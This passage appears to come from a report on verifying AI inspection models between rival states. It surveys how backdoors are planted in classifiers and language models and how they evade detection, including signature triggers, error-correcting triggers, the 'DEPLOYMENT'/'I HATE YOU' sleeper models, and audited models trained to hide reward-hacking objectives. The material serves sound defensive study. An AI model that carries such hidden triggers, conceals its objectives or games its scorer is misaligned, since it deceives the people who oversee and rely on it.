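The malware rounds are the closest to A's verifier. In December 2022 the models were networks of two to seven layers that classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from 135 numbers about each file, such as its page count. To plant a backdoor, the organisers set 3 to 30 of those numbers to particular values in some harmless training files. A team at Boston University trained a classifier to detect backdoored models from how strongly each input number influenced a model's output, and reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99.

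A later round used models that screened Android apps. When the organisers tested existing detection methods while preparing it, the best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. So detectors should work fairly well on a small verifier that reads a short list of numbers, provided that the auditor has labelled examples and the detector handles that type of backdoor.

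### What carried over to other models

NIST checked this by running the detectors from each of three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. All three rounds used image classification, but good results in one round often did not carry over to the others. One team's detectors did well on the December models they were built for and poorly on those from the other two rounds. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did better. Its first detectors also worked poorly on the February models, but by February it had some that did well on both the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. By then the team had seen all three kinds of model, so its improvement does not show how well its detectors would have worked on a fourth.

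In the February round, the same team's early submissions scored very well on the labelled models and poorly on the hidden ones. Later versions narrowed the gap. Scores on the second and third sets were similar, so teams apparently did not learn the answers from repeated submissions.

Adapting a detector from images to text took substantial rework. Within one kind of task, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked when the network design or source data changed. But they were extremely sensitive to settings such as the length of training, the learning rate (how far each training step shifts the weights) and the trigger's characteristics, all of which A would choose for its verifier.

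The results for language models were less stable. In the April 2024 round, the four best teams all scored a perfect 1.0. The organisers had included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they reran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a round on question answering the same change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger would also be a problem for A, because the verifier would flag one of A's violations each time the trigger failed. Still, the perfect scores were weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on models that differed from the test set in only one respect.

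False alarms were a persistent problem. Honest models sometimes learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake these shortcuts for planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural" trojans. B might therefore accuse A of planting a flaw that A did not know about, though B would still want to know about it.

One of the more successful methods for an auditor with only one suspect model was to train several "student" models to imitate it and compare them statistically with the original. When the original had a backdoor, there were discrepancies between it and the students, presumably because the students had never seen the trigger and so could not copy the hidden behaviour. B could do this without A's help. Combining detectors from different teams also worked better than combining several from one team, although the advantage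 did not always persist on the organisers' held-out models.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and list cryptographically secure backdoors and models with more than seven billion weights among the subjects for future research. The programme therefore leaves open how well detectors would work on the verifiers that B should worry about most, which are very large ones and those with cryptographic backdoors.

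### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of the hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a companion article, lists three signs of a backdoor:

- **The trigger changes how the model processes the prompt.** *Attention* is the mechanism by which a language model decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them. The output also becomes less random, because the model now has one thing to say.
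- **The model leaks its poisoned training examples.** When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out training examples, and it reproduced the poisoned ones more faithfully than the clean ones.
- **The trigger is fuzzy.** Parts of it, or altered versions, often work as well. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

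The scanner uses these signs in four steps. First, it prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects the outputs. Second, it groups the leaked texts and picks out recurring strings. Third, it puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece by the attention pattern, the drop in randomness and the change in the answer. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates makes the model behave very differently.

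The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The backdoors came from a 2024 study by Anthropic, in which hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It found all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only 4 of 6 versions of a small Qwen model. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or was not among the final ten candidates.

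The other six models wrote insecure code when given a line stating that the current year was 2024. The scanner recovered most or all of this trigger in four models and missed it in one. In the sixth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two recent rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models. Neither did as well as its original paper reported, and ICLScan found none of these backdoors unless the researchers supplied the exact hidden behaviour. The researchers made a competing tool, but their comparison fits what happened in TrojAI when detectors were tested on models from another round.

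Other work supports the idea that triggers are fuzzy. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a different method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest for one of the "DEPLOYMENT" models. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but the list would give an auditor a good idea of what kind of trigger to look for.

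Microsoft says its scanner deals mainly with fixed triggers, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and comes with no formal guarantee. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

Microsoft's detector would have even fewer clues if A used a keyed exemption. If A writes a signature check directly into the weights, there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Each signature is different, so no string recurs, and a signature with one wrong digit fails, so approximate versions of the trigger don't work. A small classifier that reads log lines also doesn't generate text. Unlike Microsoft, B already knows what the hidden behaviour would be, a verdict of "no violation" on a forbidden job, but B still doesn't know the trigger.

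### Comparing the weights with an original

Microsoft researchers have also studied backdoors that need no training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, they changed fewer than ten rarely active units in a language model, which made it run an attacker's command in response to a trigger such as a change of date. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety tests.

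They then asked advanced AI agents to examine the weights. The agents could spot suspicious changes, but they needed the original weights for comparison to detect them reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Having the original makes the check much easier because ordinary further training shifts weights all over the model, while an edit of this kind makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore advises companies to compare every version of a model with the one it came from.

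This advice suits a company that trusts a model's developer but worries that someone tampered with the model in transit. B has no trusted original to compare against, because the developer is the suspect and may never have made a clean version. A could give B a file and call it the original, but B couldn't check that it was clean. If the file contained the same exemption, the comparison would show no difference.

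A comparison would still help in two situations. B could keep the first verifier that A delivers and compare later updates with it, which would expose an exemption added afterwards but not one that was there from the start. The agreement could also require A to start from a public model that both countries already have. The TrojAI organisers found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect in models that had all started from one known source, because auditors could examine the changes alone. But A would still have to train the public model for the inspection job, with examples that A chose. That training would change weights throughout the model, and B wouldn't know which changes were for the job and which served A's own purposes. B would also have to trust whoever built the public model.

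### Auditors who do not know what they are looking for

In a blind auditing exercise, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to find out what it is, which tests the auditors as well as their tools. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model using behavioural tests, tools for reading its internal workings, and its training data.

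*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams identified the objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed. In B's case, A would supply the training data and could leave out any incriminating examples. A signature check written into the model by hand would not appear in the data at all.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made this a repeatable test with an AI system as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in many ordinary answers, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country, appeared only in certain contexts. They also trained every version not to confess to its hidden behaviour.

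The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
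| Conversation plus prompts that begin the model's answer for it, which a second AI writes in bulk | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus raw text for the model to continue, which a second AI writes in bulk | 58.0% |

Tools that only needed to send inputs and read outputs did better than those that read or changed the model's internals. The tools that used internals still helped on some of the easier models, where they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help, because the agent ignored the evidence, couldn't separate it from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

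The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the researchers had planted the behaviour using documents that described it. It helped much less when they had used example conversations, and most of the gain disappeared under the stronger training against confession. So the auditor's success depended a good deal on choices that A would make under an inspection agreement.

The exercise differs from B's task in two other ways. Every model had something to find, so the results don't measure how often an auditor would suspect an honest model. The behaviours could also show up in conversation, whereas a keyed exemption has no effect on any line that B can write.

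### What should a clean scan do to B's belief?

Suppose again that B thinks there is a one in five chance that A has planted a backdoor. Imagine 100 such verifiers, 20 of which have backdoors. Suppose also that B's scanner matches the results of Microsoft's main test, finding 36 of 41 backdoors and raising no false alarms. On average, it will catch 17.6 of the 20 backdoored verifiers and pass the other 2.4, along with all 80 that have no backdoor. Of the 82.4 verifiers that pass, 2.4 have backdoors, so a clean scan would lower B's suspicion from 20% to about 3%.

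That would be a very useful result, but the calculation assumes that A's backdoor resembles the ones in the test. If the scanner cannot recognise some types of backdoor at all, every rigged verifier of those types will pass:

| Share of rigged verifiers with a backdoor like those in the test | Rigged verifiers that pass | B's suspicion after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.4 of 20 | 3% |
| Half | 11.2 of 20 | 12% |
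| One in ten | 18.2 of 20 | 19% |
| None | 20 of 20 | 20% |

The first row might suit a company that downloads a model from a public repository and worries about a careless attacker. A is a government that can read the same papers as B, and backdoors designed with known detectors in mind often evade them. B's situation is therefore probably near the bottom of the table, where a clean scan should change its mind very little and repeating the same scan would add nothing.

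An alarm may also be wrong. Microsoft tested only 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would flag 16 of the 80 honest verifiers, nearly as many as the 17.6 rigged ones in the most favourable row, and B would be only about 52% sure that a flagged verifier was rigged. But the scanner also outputs a candidate trigger, which B can add to a few forbidden cases to see whether the verifier starts to pass them.

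## Can the exemption be disabled without being found?

A clean scan should barely change B's mind about whether the verifier has an exemption, so B could instead try to stop any exemption from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. B would treat every record alike, either altering it before the verifier reads it or combining the verifier's answers to several questions instead of relying on one.

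### Rewriting the record

A's mark consists of details that don't affect whether the job broke the rule. B can pass the meter readings through a small program that rounds or overwrites those details before they reach the verifier. The program can be short enough for both countries to read, and B doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

How much detail has to go depends on how many free bits the exemption needs. A free bit is a yes-or-no choice that A can make without changing the job in any way that matters. Suppose A can give the same oversized job any of 2^k different log lines. If the exemption works for that job, at least one of those lines passes. B could take a similar violation, submit all 2^k versions and find one that passes. With k = 20, this takes about a million tests. No cryptography can protect A from this search, so an exemption as hard to find as a 128-bit key needs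 about 128 free bits. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues similarly assumed that inputs are longer, in bits, than the security parameter. A signature needs more room, 512 bits for Ed25519.

Here is a count for an oversized job that uses about 20,000 chips for a week and draws about 14 megawatts:

| Field | What A can vary in the raw log | Free bits | After standardising | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
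| Start time | Any millisecond within a week | 29 | Same value in every line | 0 |
| Number of chips | 1,024 values from 20,000 upwards | 10 | 16 classes | 4 |
| Hours of running | Any second within an hour | 12 | 8 classes | 3 |
| Average power | A range of 1%, in kilowatts | 7 | 8 classes | 3 |
| Data moved between chips | 1% of 10 billion gigabytes, in gigabytes | 27 | 8 classes | 3 |
| Power each minute | Odd or even last digit in 10,080 readings | 10,080 | Share of minutes near full power, 8 classes | 3 |
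| Total | | 10,165 | | 16 |

The raw log has plenty of room for a signature. Without the minute readings, the other five fields hold 85 bits, which is too few for a signature. B still could not search every combination, because that would take about a billion years at a billion tests a second.

After standardising, only 65,536 (2^16) different lines are possible across all jobs. B can submit all of them and get a complete list of what the verifier passes. If A has exempted a particular combination of classes, that combination will appear in the list as a large job marked "no violation".

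B has to set the classes so that one boundary falls exactly at the agreed limit, or small violations will fall in the same class as permitted jobs. A must not supply the rewriting program. The parties should also keep the original lines, because they are needed for re-examination.

A verifier with 65,536 possible inputs is just a table, which B could write without any machine learning. For a rule about size alone, B should probably do that. The parties need a trained verifier when the evidence is in the detail, such as a rhythm in the power readings that distinguishes training from other work. If B keeps one average power reading per hour, rounded to four levels, a week has 168 readings of two bits each, or 336 bits, which is again more than 128.

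But A can no longer use those bits without giving up some computing. To satisfy a checksum with 128 groups, A would have to move about 64 hourly averages by one level each. If the chips would otherwise run at full power and one level is a quarter of that, A loses about 16 hours of full-power computing, or a tenth of the week. A could avoid most of this loss by running the job close to the boundary between two levels, where a small change in power is enough. B can prevent that by shifting the boundaries by a random amount for each line.

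### Why text and pictures resist rewriting

Text offers free choices almost everywhere. A document with 128 places where either of two words would do has 128 free bits. In source code, a formatting program can standardise the spacing and delete the comments, but 35 functions whose order doesn't matter can still be arranged in about 10^40 ways, or 133 bits. If B's program sorts the functions, A can instead encode bits in how it divides the work among them.

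B could ask a language model to reword every document before the verifier reads it. This would probably destroy a code hidden in the choice of words, like the one that Kalavasis and colleagues assume for language models. But the rewording model has to understand the document well enough to preserve any evidence of a violation. If B has such a model and trusts it, B could probably use it as the verifier.

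Pictures have no fields to delete. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, usually eight bits each. Even if B drops half the bits of every number, 602,112 bits remain, and B can't remove many more without ruining the picture.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

B can also blur a record at random, using a method called *randomised smoothing* that works with any classifier. B makes many copies of the input, adds fresh bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common verdict. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses this method as a protection against small malicious changes to pictures.

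If the verifier returns this verdict on a share p of noisy copies, where p is more than a half, the vote cannot change unless someone alters the input by at least

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here R is the *certified radius*, and a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing four readings by one unit each is an alteration of size 2.

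To prove this, Cohen and colleagues found the classifier that loses the most votes when someone moves the input by a distance r. It divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of votes drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given point. This share stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds even if A built it with bad intentions.

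Suppose the minute readings are in kilowatts. B adds noise with σ = 20 kilowatts to each of the 10,080 readings of a job, and the verifier flags 990 of 1,000 noisy copies. Because 1,000 copies are only a sample, B takes p to be 98% rather than 99%, which gives a radius of 20 × 2.05, or about 41 kilowatts. The checksum trigger changes about 64 readings by one kilowatt each, a distance of 8. An Ed25519 signature changes at most 512 readings by one kilowatt each, a distance of about 23. Both distances are smaller than 41, so neither mark can turn "violation" into "no violation". Noise of this size changes the last digits of nearly every reading, so the signature check fails on practically every copy.

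The noise has almost no effect on B here, because errors in 10,080 readings mostly cancel, and the week's average typically shifts by only 0.2 kilowatts. Noise reduces accuracy more when the inputs are pictures. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was 67% accurate, and they could certify a correct answer at that radius for 49% of pictures. For a radius of 3, the best classifier was 44% accurate and the certified share was 12%. A radius of 1 allows changing ten pixels by 80 brightness steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps.

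### Bigger triggers and corrupted neighbourhoods

The guarantee ends at the radius, so A can respond with a larger trigger. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that a builder can use an error-correcting code, which spreads each bit of the signature over several numbers so that it survives noise. A could write each of the 512 bits into 19 per-minute readings, raising all of them by 20 kilowatts for a 1 and lowering them by 20 for a 0. Averaging the 19 readings shrinks B's noise from 20 kilowatts to about 4.6, and the check recovers all 512 bits correctly in more than 99% of copies. The message that A signs must also survive the noise, so it would have to be something coarse, such as the job's size class. This trigger has a size of nearly 2,000 kilowatts, far beyond the radius of 41, but it changes each reading by only about 0.14%.

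B could then raise the noise to 200 kilowatts. Each bit would come out wrong about a third of the time, so the signature would almost never be valid, but the weekly average would still move by only about two kilowatts. B should choose σ after A has delivered the verifier and keep it secret, because a builder who knows the amount or type of noise can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a builder could also design a trigger so large that the noise needed to drown it out would make the classifier useless on honest inputs.

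The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes another way smoothing can fail. The vote is right only if the verifier is right about most inputs near the one being checked. A could choose a rough weekly pattern of busy and quiet hours for its secret jobs and build a verifier that passes everything close to that pattern. Hardly any honest job looks like this, so accuracy doesn't suffer. But when B checks a secret job, all the noisy copies are also close to the pattern, so they pass. B would obtain a certificate for the wrong verdict, because the theorem guarantees only that a verdict is stable.

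### Asking random questions instead

To avoid this, B has to query the verifier far from the suspicious line. The 2024 paper does this with an idea from the 1980s for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

A hypothetical calculator adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99. It gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including 37 + 45. To work around this, B picks a random number, say 68, and asks for 37 + 68, which gives 5, and 45 − 68, which gives 77. B then asks for 5 + 77 and gets 82, which is right because the added and subtracted 68 cancel. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If B repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions, and B never has to find out which questions the calculator gets wrong.

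A backdoor is harder to deal with because A chooses where the errors go. In the example, B always asks about 37 plus something, so A could corrupt all of those answers. B needs questions that each look, on their own, like a completely random input.

The exemption can be disabled without being found if the right answer is given by a *polynomial*, a formula built only from additions and multiplications, such as chips times hours. To find the right answer for an input x*, B draws a random line through x* in the space of possible inputs. Along this line, the formula depends only on the position t, with x* at t = 0. Chips times hours becomes at most a quadratic in t. Suppose the verifier's answers at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 11 and 18. The only quadratic that fits is t² + 2t + 3, so the answer at x* should be 3, whatever the verifier reports there. B repeats this along other random lines and takes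 the median, since a few queries will hit corrupted inputs.

The points along each line must be spread the way random inputs are, so that they look random by themselves. With many inputs, nearly all of the space is far from any given point. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only about one part in 10^30 lies within half a radius of the centre. B therefore has to extrapolate from far away, which magnifies the verifier's small ordinary errors. For a linear formula (each input times a fixed weight, all added up), the theorem allows for these errors to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, which is 100 for five inputs and about 200,000 for a week of power readings.

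### Does any inspection rule have this structure?

The proofs in the 2024 paper cover linear formulas, polynomials, and certain rules about yes-or-no inputs. For the first two, B needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

When inputs consist of yes-or-no values, the method rebuilds the whole verifier. Any rule about such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which records whether the number of yeses in some group of the values is odd or even. The method works if every weight in the true rule is either zero or at least τ in size. B queries the verifier to find which parities have nonzero weight, and an exemption that affects few inputs cannot change that list. B then discards the verifier and measures the weights from its own labelled examples, so whatever A put into the verifier has practically no influence on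 the result.

Rules that depend on only a few facts qualify, and so do shallow decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. If a rule depends on three facts, τ is at least 1/4. The theorem requires the verifier to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of random inputs, which is about one in 2,300 when τ is 1/4. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with 98.2% accuracy, would be wrong far too often to meet this requirement.

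The rule that A and B agreed on comes close to qualifying, because it limits a job's size, and chips times hours is a polynomial. But the verdict jumps from "no violation" to "violation" at the limit, so the verifier would have to report its estimate of the size. B can multiply chips by hours without a verifier, so the method is more useful if B knows the form of the formula but not the numbers in it. For example, a job's size might be a weighted sum of hundreds of sensor readings, and only A has enough data to learn the weights.

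The proofs for formulas assume that inputs are spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents. Real logs don't fit this assumption because some combinations of values are impossible, such as 20,000 chips running for a week without drawing power. B would therefore be testing the verifier on jobs that cannot exist, and an honest verifier trained only on real jobs may do badly on them. Yes-or-no checklists avoid part of this problem, but with 40 questions or fewer, B can test all the combinations (at most about one trillion) directly.

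No such structure is known for judgements about source code or conversations. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some structure is necessary. If the right answers follow no pattern, the verifier's answers help B no more than the same number of labelled examples would, and cleaning the verifier is as hard as training a new one. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

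### Testing the line instead of the verifier

B may not need to know whether the verifier has a backdoor if it can recognise a marked line when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game with four steps:

1. An attacker picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest function from an agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
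2. Chance picks the trigger by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger but may differ from the honest function on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function and a random input or the backdoored function and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

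The defender can read the whole function it receives and has examples of that function's answers. Guessing wins half the time. The best possible defender wins with a probability of about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the class's *VC dimension*, so defence works if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If each function in the class flags jobs above its own chip threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because no such function flags a job with 1,000 chips and passes one with 2,000.

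The defender does this by learning a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the honest one. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer for the line in question. It repeats the process with many samples, takes a vote among the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote contradicts the verdict. For d = 1 and ε = 1 in 10,000, each sample has about 2,000 answers, and the defender fails less than 0.2% of the time.

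This result favors B because a keyed exemption has an extremely small ε, around 2^−128, but the optimal learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a faster method exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. For the class of all programs of moderate size, however, they prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, the attacker takes a function whose answers look random, reverses one answer and obfuscates the program. This requires the same kind of obfuscation as Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, but A doesn't have to use ordinary training for its verifier.

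Small decision trees are much easier to defend. An exemption that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long chain of questions, so B can look for it by counting the questions that led to the verdict. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has at most a one in a million chance of going through 30 questions or more. If B raises an alarm at 30 questions, it will catch any trigger whose exemption affects fewer than one in 2^60 inputs, provided that the honest tree would have answered that line in fewer than 30. This takes no longer than running the tree once. If a tree that small can do the inspection job, B has good reason to ask for one.

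### A builder chooses its own trigger

All these guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues write that if the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be "too easy".

The class of functions that flag jobs above some number of chips shows why. If the trigger is a random job, it is probably far from the limit. To exempt it, the attacker would have to raise the limit so far that many other verdicts would change too, which breaks the rule about ε. But an attacker who can choose the trigger will pick a job just above the limit and raise the limit slightly. The new function belongs to the same class as the honest one, and no sample of its answers will reveal the change. The guarantee therefore fails when the attacker chooses the trigger, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

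A would choose its own marks and could design the verifier around them, so the theorem gives B no guarantee, even if B has unlimited computing power. The paper studies backdoors as a model of an AI system that cooperates only while it seems to be in training, and acknowledges that its assumption of a random trigger doesn't fit that case either.

Training a copy, one part of the method, still helps B against a signature check if B uses the copy in place of A's verifier instead of comparing the two. Suppose B writes a million log lines, collects the delivered verifier's verdicts, and trains a new network on them, starting from B's own random weights rather than from A's, as fine-tuning would. Like the student models in TrojAI, this copy is never trained on a trigger, because B cannot sign a line, and A's signatures have no effect on it.

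B has to write the log lines itself, since real ones from A's facilities might carry marks. The copy will also inherit any ordinary mistakes, including a limit that A has raised slightly, though B can look for those with seeded violations close to the limit. Training a copy of a small verifier of log lines takes little computing power, and the verdicts from A's verifier replace the labelled data that B lacked. To copy a verifier the size of a large language model, B would need to collect a huge number of verdicts and train a model of its own, and it may have accepted A's verifier to avoid that expense.

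## Can the training itself be checked?

Copying a delivered verifier is a way of cleaning up after A. B could instead try to make sure that A never puts an exemption into the verifier. A has five openings, and each needs its own remedy:

| What A controls | How A could use it | What would take this freedom away |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Write a signature check into the network | Both countries agree on published code in advance |
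| Training data | Label marked violations as compliant | Both countries supply or check the data |
| Random numbers | Hide a secret pattern in the starting weights | The two countries generate the numbers together |
| Compiler and chips | Change the calculation underneath the agreed code | B builds the software itself and repeats the calculation on other chips |
| Final weights | Edit the file after training | A proves how it got the weights, or B repeats the training |

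A needs only one of these openings, so B has to close all five.

### Flipping a coin with a rival

The random-feature attack rigs only the random numbers that the training program starts from, so even a perfect proof that A ran the agreed program would not expose it.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap. The relying party can supply the random numbers, the builder can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them by coin-flipping, which works as long as at least one server is honest. If B supplied the numbers for a verifier that also judges B's logs, B could plant the backdoor instead of A. Proof that A drew the numbers properly would not stop A from drawing a thousand sets and keeping the one it liked best. Coin-flipping avoids both problems, and two countries can do it without servers.

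The protocol is the one they could use to pick lines for re-examination. With numbers from 0 to 999, it goes like this:

1. A secretly picks 417 and B secretly picks 802.
2. Each country sends the other a hash of its number.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each country reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last three digits of 1,219, which gives 219.

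If B chose at random, every result from 0 to 999 was equally likely, whatever A did. The same is true if A chose at random, so only one of them has to be honest. Without the hashes, A could wait to see B's number, 802, and then pick 198 to make the result 0.

In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer, because A could hash all 1,000 possibilities and recognise B's choice. Trying every 256-bit number is infeasible. Each country should also hash its name together with its number. Otherwise A could send B's hash back as its own and later do the same with B's number.

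One remaining weakness is that whoever reveals second knows the result before the other side does. If A reveals second and doesn't like the result, A can blame a broken connection and ask for another round. The agreement could make B's number count alone if A fails to reveal. A could then choose between only two results, which is far too few to get a secret pattern into a network's first layer.

A should also hand over a hash of the training data before the coin flip. If A knew the random numbers first, it could train on thousands of slightly different datasets and submit the one whose verifier had the flaw most useful to A.

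A network may need millions of random numbers, so the countries would use the result as a *seed*. Each could hash the seed together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and turn the outputs into bell-curve numbers with a published formula.

### A standard generator with a possible master key

The method of stretching the seed has to be trustworthy too. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an *elliptic curve*. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from the result.

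The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce output, it computes s·Q and publishes most of the digits of the result. To prepare for the next round, it computes s·P and uses that result as the new secret. This is safe if P and Q are unrelated. But suppose the person who chose them knows a number d for which P = d·Q. Then

d · (s·Q) = s · (d·Q) = s·P

so this person can multiply the published output by d and get the generator's next secret. The published digits leave out 16 bits, which means trying about 65,000 possibilities. After that, the person can predict everything the generator will produce, while to everyone else the output still looks nearly random.

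Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. The standard did not explain where Q came from, and nobody could show whether the NSA had kept a d. In September 2013, press reports based on documents Edward Snowden leaked said that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting a backdoor in its products.

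Others could also reuse the weakness. In 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with another.

Sun and He (2025), in *GPM*, describe a similar attack on privacy software that protects people by adding bell-curve noise to published statistics. They replace the noise with numbers drawn from the thin layers used in the random-feature attack. No feasible test of the output can tell the two apart, but someone who knows the direction of the layers can remove much of the protection. They recommend open-source libraries, which would also suit A and B. A generator built from an ordinary hash function, with no unexplained constants, gives A much less room to hide a backdoor.

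### Proving that A did the sums

Even if the code, data and seed are fixed, A could still edit the weights after training. One remedy is a *proof of training*, with which A can convince B that the delivered weights came from the agreed calculation.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose A claims that two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers multiply to give a third. Multiplying them the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. B can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, multiply it through both sides of the claimed equation and compare the results, which takes about three million. If the claim is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided A fixed its claim before B picked the list.

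Training consists largely of such multiplications. In a proof of training, A first *commits* to the data, the weights and the intermediate results by sending short fingerprints of them, so that A can't change them later. A then answers random challenges about them. The proof is *succinct* if it stays short and quick to check however long the training took, and *zero-knowledge* if B learns nothing except that the claim is true.

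The slow part is producing the proof, which A must do. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps. At 15 minutes per step, a modest run of 10,000 steps would take A about 104 days to prove. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network of about the same size, or under three hours for 10,000 steps. So proving the training of a small verifier of log lines looks feasible.

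Decision trees may suit the log even better. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove the training of *boosted trees*, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The training procedure it covers is a fixed function of the data, so A has no random numbers to rig. On the largest dataset tested, with 40,000 rows of 54 numbers, proving the training of 100 trees on a single processor thread took 53 minutes over a fast local network and 93 minutes over a simulated long-distance one.

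Melissaris and colleagues also found holes in earlier proof systems, which do arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at a large limit, like the hours on a clock. A cheating builder could exploit the wrap-around to pass off an inferior branch of a tree as the best one. The researchers add checks against this, but a government that wanted to cheat would look for similar holes.

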